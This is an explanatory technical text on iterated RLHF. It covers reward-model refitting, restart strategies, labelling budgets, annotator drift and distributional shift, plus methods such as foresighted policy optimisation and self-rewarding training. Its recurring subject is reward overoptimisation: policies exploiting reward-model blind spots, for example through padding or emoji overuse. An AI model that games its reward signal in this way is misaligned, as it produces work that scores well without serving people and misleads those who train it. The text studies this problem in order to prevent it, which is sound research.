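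The result differs from the straight-line example with a moving reference, in which old data caused the policy to overshoot. In that example, the data were unlimited and the model could not fit both old and new responses. In this experiment, labels were scarce, and the policies restarted from the SFT model, so they again passed through the region the old data covered.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also found that the policy did better when its reward model was trained on a mixture of two kinds of preference pairs than on either kind alone. The original reward model had labelled some of the pairs, and the others compared the policy's responses from before and after an update.

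With the 70-million-parameter proxies, every method tested for combining old reward models worked about as well as using the latest one. With the 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked much better, and by the fourth round these methods nearly matched training on all the data.

The SFT model was the most reliable starting point for each round's policy. Policies that started from the previous round's policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though each round used a new reward model trained on their latest responses. The team attributes this to responses losing variety after long training. If nearly all of a policy's responses to a prompt share the same fault, PPO has few better ones to reinforce.

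The intermediate starting point mixes the parameters of two policies:

start of round k = (1 − η) · start of round k − 1 + η · policy from round k − 1

With η = 1 the starting policy is the last policy, and with η = 0 it never changes. Intermediate values led to steady improvement on average, especially with the larger proxies, but runs that had badly overoptimised still did not recover. A restart avoids this problem by discarding the damaged policy, but it also discards anything good the policy had learned.

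Bai and colleagues also trained a new policy in every round, and Meta started each new Llama 2 version from the base model. Dong and colleagues instead continued from the last policy, which halved the training time with no loss of performance. They kept the SFT model as the reference throughout, so the KL penalty still included the policy's movement in earlier rounds. When Wolf and colleagues used an intermediate starting point, they measured the penalty from that point, which excluded earlier movement.

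Old responses can also preserve skills that the latest policy has lost. Until its fourth version, Llama 2 learned only by imitating the highest-scoring responses sampled from earlier models. The third version, using only samples from the second, became worse at writing rhyming lines. The team then added the best samples from all earlier versions and reports considerable improvement, but gives no figures.

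With all data pooled and a restart in every round, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed over the four rounds, but only slightly after the third. Some overoptimisation remained under every combination of choices. The team also rescaled the two models' scores to the same mean and variance and compared their distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier. The discrepancy grew again as the policy moved far from the SFT model, even when the average scores were close. This measure can reveal a mismatch that averages hide, but a low value does not show that two models agree, because models that rank the same responses in opposite orders can still have identical score distributions.

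### Deciding when to stop

The example shows that refitting the reward model after the policy has moved may be too late, so developers need a warning during each round. Bai and colleagues tested one by splitting their original comparison data in half, training a reward model on each half, and training a policy against only one of the models. The two models' scores for the policy agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. Developers can use this divergence to detect when the policy has begun to exploit errors specific to one half of the data, but not errors that both models share.

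Meta similarly checked Llama 2 against a more general reward model trained on open-source data. The team found no divergence from its own reward models and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations, and the team used results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. In the next annotation round, people compared responses from the old and new models. These comparisons tested the new version and supplied training data.

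Nie and colleagues' reward model for user conversations usually scored a new version of the policy above the previous one in 50% to 65% of cases. For version 12, this win rate was 70.7%, but on internal test conversations it was 43.7%. In a week-long trial with real users, version 12 barely changed how many people used the characters and reduced how much they used them by 2.9%. Because of this result, the team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two rates, as a sign of overoptimisation, and aims for about 60%.

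The three later versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. But the limit is based on one failure among eight public releases. Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions, and the team changed its annotation guidelines and data to correct this. The lower win rates therefore may not explain the whole recovery. The trials measured engagement, which can rise without the responses improving in any other way.

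A separate trial by the same team suggests that prompts also need refreshing. Starting from the same checkpoint, they trained one policy on prompts from conversations with the latest model and another on prompts from older models. The policy trained on recent prompts increased usage by 10.6% relative to the other. A chat prompt includes the conversation so far, so old prompts contain replies that the current policy would not write.

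### What experiments with small models can show

The design choices that Wolf and colleagues compared would be very expensive to test on a large model with human labels. Even with small models, four rounds took about 35 hours on one processor for each seed and combination of choices, plus about 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. Using small models let them repeat runs and separate the effects of the choices, which isn't possible from Anthropic's or Meta's development history.

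Their conditions differ from a production system's in ways that affect the results. The proxy had 70 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the policy it scored, whereas the character model and its reward model both had 70 billion. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, compared with 0.005 to 0.01 for Llama 2, and policies moved more than 200 nats from the SFT model. Bai and colleagues also used a weak KL coefficient, 0.001, but their policies typically stayed within 100 nats. A team that stops training earlier may never produce a policy as damaged as those that failed to recover.

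Wolf and colleagues justify their small policy by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size mattered little, but applying that finding to a policy with 410 million parameters is an extrapolation. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, combining old reward models became competitive when the reward model grew from only 70 to 160 million parameters, so the ranking of methods could change again with reward models hundreds of times larger.

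The finding that fresh responses make labels more useful is more likely to carry over, because it agrees with the controlled comparison at 52 billion parameters and with the character model's accuracy figures. The advantage of keeping all the data may shrink when each batch is large. The gold model in these simulations also applied the same standard in every round, so old and new labels never conflicted. Human annotators can change their standards between rounds, and pooling would then mix labels based on different standards.

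## What repeated collection costs and how it can fail

Each round of iterated RLHF needs new comparisons, which cost far more than refitting the reward model. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that commissioning a human preference pair costs $1.30 to $1.55 in annotator labour alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of open reward models, gives a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair for its own data. Fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair.

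### A budget for four rounds

Suppose a team collects 10,000 pairs in each of four rounds, keeps them all, and refits the reward model from scratch each time. The four fits use 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 pairs, or 100,000 in total. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour. That run trained only a small set of added parameters. A preference pair contains two responses, so this budget assumes twice the price, or about $3.50 per 10,000 pairs.

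| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels at $1.30 to $1.55 | 40,000 pairs | $52,000 to $62,000 |
| Refitting the reward model | 100,000 pairs over four fits | $35 |
| Labelling time at 2,500 pairs a week | 40,000 pairs | 16 weeks |

Fitting only the latest batch would save $21. Even if full training of a larger reward model cost a hundred times as much, it would add only $3,500, so computing cost doesn't justify discarding old pairs. The budget excludes policy training, which took Lanchantin and colleagues 40 GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter policy. At the same price per label, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would have cost $1.8 million to $2.2 million.

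The delay is harder to reduce than the computing cost. Collecting each batch takes four weeks, and training must pause or continue while people judge responses the policy may no longer produce. Adding more annotators shortens the delay but makes it harder to hold them all to the same standard.

Later labels can also be less informative. When two responses differ by 1 point, people prefer the better one 73% of the time, and about 14 labels are enough to establish which it is with 95% confidence. When they differ by 0.2 points, people prefer the better one 55% of the time, and about 380 labels are needed. A reward model can combine evidence from many pairs, but the responses still have to differ. The number of pairs needed to learn a feature's weight is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the feature's spread. If training halves that spread, the team needs 40,000 pairs to learn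 as much as it did from 10,000, and the cost of the round rises from $13,000 to $52,000. The benefit may also be shrinking, since Wolf and colleagues saw only slight improvement after their third round.

Changes in the annotators or their instructions can make old and new labels conflict. Suppose the original guidelines lead annotators to favour thorough answers by 0.5 points, and new guidelines in the fourth round lead them to favour concise ones by the same amount. Three quarters of the pooled labels follow the old guidelines, so the reward model still favours thorough answers by about 0.25 points. A drop in its accuracy on the new batch would look the same whether the policy or the guidelines had changed.

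Developers can separate the two by asking current annotators to relabel some old pairs. Relabelling 500 pairs would cost about $700 and measure agreement with the old labels to within about 4 percentage points. There is little direct evidence on how much such changes matter. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) noted in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that no public research had yet examined the effects of different annotator instructions. They also noted that developers often pay annotators per example, which rewards cutting corners.

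### The policy chooses what the reward model learns next

Casper and colleagues warn that iterated RLHF is prone to *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in the data caused by the learning system itself. Features that the reward model scores too high become more common in the feedback data, and features that it scores too low disappear. Once the policy stops producing varied alternatives, people can no longer correct the error by comparing them.

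Suppose the SFT model writes two equally good styles of answer, A and B, half the time each, and the reward model underrates B by 0.5 points. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes B only 0.7% of the time. Of 10,000 new pairs sampled from that policy, about 130 compare A with B, which is enough to show that the styles are about equally good. If the error is 1 point, B's share falls to one in 22,000, and the batch probably contains only about one such comparison. The other pairs compare A with A, so the reward model can learn from them which A answers are best but not whether B is as good as A.

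Casper and colleagues consider this problem tractable. Developers can, for instance, keep sampling from earlier policies, though part of each batch then consists of responses the current policy rarely produces.

### The gradient term that standard training leaves out

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy, with parameters θ, moves first. The reward model responds with φ*(θ), the parameters that best fit the labels on that policy's responses. If J is the usual KL-penalised objective, a policy that took this response into account would maximise

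F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

By the chain rule, the gradient has two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The rest is the *steering term*, which measures how a change in the policy would change the next reward model and therefore the policy's future score. PPO and similar algorithms leave it out.

For example, suppose the true reward is again 2x − x² and the policy always writes a response with the same value of x. Annotators compare it with a fixed reference response at x = 0, whose true reward is 0. The reward model is w · x, and an exact fit to unlimited labels gives w = 2 − x. The policy takes small steps with no KL penalty, and the reward model is refitted after every step.

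| x | Fitted w | Score and true reward | Ordinary gradient | Steering term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The full gradient is zero at x = 1, where the true reward is highest. The ordinary gradient stays positive until x = 2, so standard training goes past the peak and stops where the true reward is no higher than at the start. In every row, the reward model's score for the policy's current response is exactly right, but the model wrongly predicts that a little more of the feature would be better. Each refit corrects the score of the current response, but the policy then moves to a different one.

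Gauthier and colleagues call this failure *alignment collapse*. The policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting responses does not bring it back to the best policy. This happens even though every step is small, unlike the overshooting in the one-feature example with β = 0.02, where the policy moved too far between refits.

The result also depends on which responses are compared. If both come from the current policy and vary around its mean, the comparisons show the local slope of the true reward, which is positive below x = 1 and negative above it. Standard training with small steps then stops near x = 1, even if the reward model is linear.

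### A penalty for steering the reward model

Gauthier and colleagues propose *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), which adds an estimate of the missing term to the policy's objective. The exact term requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every reward-model parameter, which is infeasible for a large model. A simpler version adds this correction to each response's score:

−γ · (r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

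Here r is the reward model's score, U is the true reward, ‖∇r‖² measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The correction penalises overrated responses and favours underrated ones. In the example, the policy stops at exactly x = 1 when γ = 1. With γ = 0.1 it stops at 1.59 and gets a true reward of 0.65, and with γ = 10 it stops at 0.53 and gets 0.78.

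This version needs the true reward, which developers do not have. The "lookahead" version replaces the correction with the change in a response's score between two successive reward models. If retraining has just lowered the score, the old model had probably overrated the response. In the example, however, this correction disappears once the policy and the reward model stop changing, so it would slow the drift towards x = 2 but not prevent it.

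The team first tested FPO on problems with a known true reward. In one, the policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and the reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. Standard training approached the best point and then drifted away, while FPO with the true-reward correction converged close to it. Widening the reward model's layers to 256 units largely eliminated this drift without FPO. Keeping all past samples also let standard training approach the best point, but keeping only the latest 500 did not reliably help.

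They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy for 500 steps. At each step, the policy generated eight short responses to a prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. A larger language model, Qwen3.5 9B, judged the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
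|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true reward against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true reward against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead version, the only one that developers could use, had a small advantage, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029. That test accounts for variation between questions but not between training runs, and the team ran each method only once. The "human" preferences came from a frozen copy of the starting model and favored responses to which that copy assigned higher probability. The comparisons also omit the starting model, so they do not show whether standard training collapsed or improved the model less.

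Real labelling pipelines meet the basic premise of the theory, because the policy supplies the new data and its training ignores the effect on later reward models. Other conditions differ:

- The theory fits the reward model only to the current policy's responses, while Anthropic and Meta kept earlier comparisons.
- The main pairwise analysis compares each response with one from a fixed reference policy. Anthropic and Meta compared responses from recent policies with each other.
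- The derivation requires a single best setting of the reward model's parameters and a loss that curves upwards in every direction around it. The team checked the curvature at 81 points in its small neural-network experiment, and the condition failed at all of them.
- Collapse was worst when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. Production reward models are much larger, but nobody knows how closely they can represent human judgement.

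The first two differences and the capacity results suggest that production systems are less prone to collapse than the systems in these experiments, but they do not rule collapse out.

### A length preference that every annotator shares

New labels can correct a reward model's mistake only if the people or AI judges who supply them do not share it. In the earlier length example, a reward model that added 0.005 points per token raised the average response length at β = 0.1 from 200 to 380 tokens, past the 300 tokens at which true value peaks. Annotators who judge true value will rate the longest of these responses lower, and a line fitted to their labels will subtract 0.004 points per token, so the next round will shorten the responses.

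Now suppose that all annotators favour padding by 0.005 points per token at every length. Their labels on the 380-token responses show the same preference, so the new reward model has the same slope. If each round uses the last policy as its reference, the average length rises from 200 tokens to 380, then 560, then 740. If the SFT model stays the reference, the average stays at 380, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

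Hiring more annotators averages out their individual errors but not a preference they share, such as one for longer answers. Held-out labels don't reveal this preference because they contain it too. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that evaluation by human approval will share the errors of training on human approval. Using an AI judge in every round has the same problem, and Soumik found that several judges favour padding.

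Lanchantin and colleagues observed that a fixed reward model's preference for length made responses longer as training went on, even though the policy kept generating fresh ones. They therefore chose the final checkpoint by reward adjusted for length.

### How fresh the data need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they refreshed the model that generated responses for DPO training. Besides the chat experiment described earlier, they trained separate policies on maths problems, where a program checked the answers. A dash means they report no result for that setting.

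| Training method | MATH500 | NuminaMath | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0 |
| DPO, responses generated before training | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8 |
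| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1 |

Occasional refreshing gave nearly all of the benefit. On maths, refreshing every 100 steps was as good as refreshing every step, within the margin of error, but on chat the team found that interval too unstable with the settings it used. How long refreshing can be delayed therefore depends on the task and on how fast the policy changes.

A program or reward model scored these responses immediately. People could supply the chat comparisons instead, but 1,500 steps with about 31 prompts each would require around 47,000 comparisons. At the earlier rates, that would cost $61,000 to $73,000 and take 19 weeks, a little more than the four-round budget. Collecting new comparisons every ten steps would require about 310 at a time, less than a day's work for the Skywork annotators, but training would have to pause about 150 times. Collecting a single comparison for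 each of the 1,000 prompts before training would cost about $1,400.

Casper and colleagues describe the same trade-off for ordinary RLHF. Collecting labels too often wastes information the policy has not yet used, but collecting them too rarely lets the policy reach regions where the reward model is unreliable. They suggest using KL divergence or disagreement within an ensemble to detect overoptimisation during training.

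### Combining old comparisons with new exploration

A team that already has a large dataset may need new labels only for what it leaves out. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, analyse this case. Their method, HPO, shares its full name with the HyPO of Song and colleagues but works differently, because it collects new labels. At each step:

1. The current policy writes one response to a prompt, a second policy built from earlier versions writes another, and an annotator compares them.
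2. The method combines all new pairs collected so far with a random sample of old ones.
3. DPO fits the next policy to the combined data, with an extra term that favours responses unlike those the second policy writes.

Too large a sample of old pairs discourages exploration, but with too small a sample the method relearns what the old labels already show.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features, and the old data reveal little about h of the d directions in which those features can vary. Bose and colleagues prove that the hybrid method's shortfall after T new comparisons is at most proportional to √(d · h/T), ignoring logarithmic factors. On the hardest problems, purely offline and purely online methods have a shortfall of at least order √(d²/T), where T is the number of comparisons they use. With 100 features and 20 poorly covered directions, the hybrid bound therefore gives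 the same guarantee with about a fifth as many new labels as it would require without useful old data. For example, 2,000 new labels would replace 10,000, reducing the labelling cost from $13,000 to $2,600.

The old data doesn't need to contain any of the best policy's responses, because mediocre responses can still show how much each feature matters. But the theorem assumes that old and new labels reflect the same preferences, so a change in annotation guidelines would undermine it. It also ignores the cost of the old labels. The bound's constant factor grows as e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward, so the proportions are more informative than the absolute numbers.

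Bose and colleagues tested HPO in a simulation with 500 possible responses and 500 old comparisons, which were too few for the offline methods to do well. With the same total number of comparisons, including the old ones, HPO had a smaller shortfall than the online and offline methods. They did not test it on a language model.

### AI labels and self-rewarding training

*Human or Synthetic?* puts the cost of a synthetic pair at about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation. This covers generating the responses with an 8-billion-parameter model and comparing them with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The 40,000 pairs in the four-round budget would cost $408 for helpfulness or $776 for summarisation, instead of at least $52,000. AI labels also remove most of the delay, which makes frequent refreshing practical.

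The savings can pay for some human checking. Labelling 1,000 pairs by hand in each round would cost about $1,400 and measure the judge's agreement with people to within about 3 percentage points. Developers need to repeat the check because the judge faces distribution shift too. The Skywork team combined human and automatic methods on a larger scale, with people fully verifying fewer than 500,000 pairs and automatic methods curating tens of millions more. The team credits the human effort with most of the performance gains.

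Methods such as SAVE and R2M save more by training the reward model on its own rankings. *Self-rewarding* training drops the separate reward model altogether and has the policy judge its own responses. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theory of why this can improve a model over several rounds. They define the reward as the log-probability that the current policy gives a response:

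reward in round t = log π_t(y | x)

With the current policy as the reference and β = 1, the exact solution squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a policy answers the South African question with Zuma 50% of the time, Ramaphosa 40% and someone else 10%. Over four rounds, Zuma's share rises to 60%, 71%, 86% and then 97%, leaving the policy confident and consistent but nearly always wrong. If Ramaphosa had started with 50%, the same procedure would have made the policy nearly always right.

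The theorem guarantees only this kind of confidence. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

(1 / (G · δ · √n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(n·c))^((T−1)/2)]

Here n is the number of pairs per round and T is the number of rounds. G is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the next one. The constant c is the lowest probability that any round's policy, including the initial one, assigns to its top answer on any prompt. κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the initial policy's probability for its top answer. The proof assumes that G and c are above zero and that the model can represent the best policy in each round.

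Fu and colleagues emphasise that the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model. But their definitions imply that κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, so this term is never larger than the 1/√c term beside it. More rounds can therefore reduce the stated bound by at most half. The bound also does not measure whether people would prefer the top answer, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to match an outside preference.

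The theory also avoids the question of length by assuming that all responses have the same number of tokens. Without that assumption, log-probability strongly favours short responses, because every extra token can only lower it. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 100-token answer has a reward of −50 and a 200-token answer has a reward of −100, however useful the extra content is.
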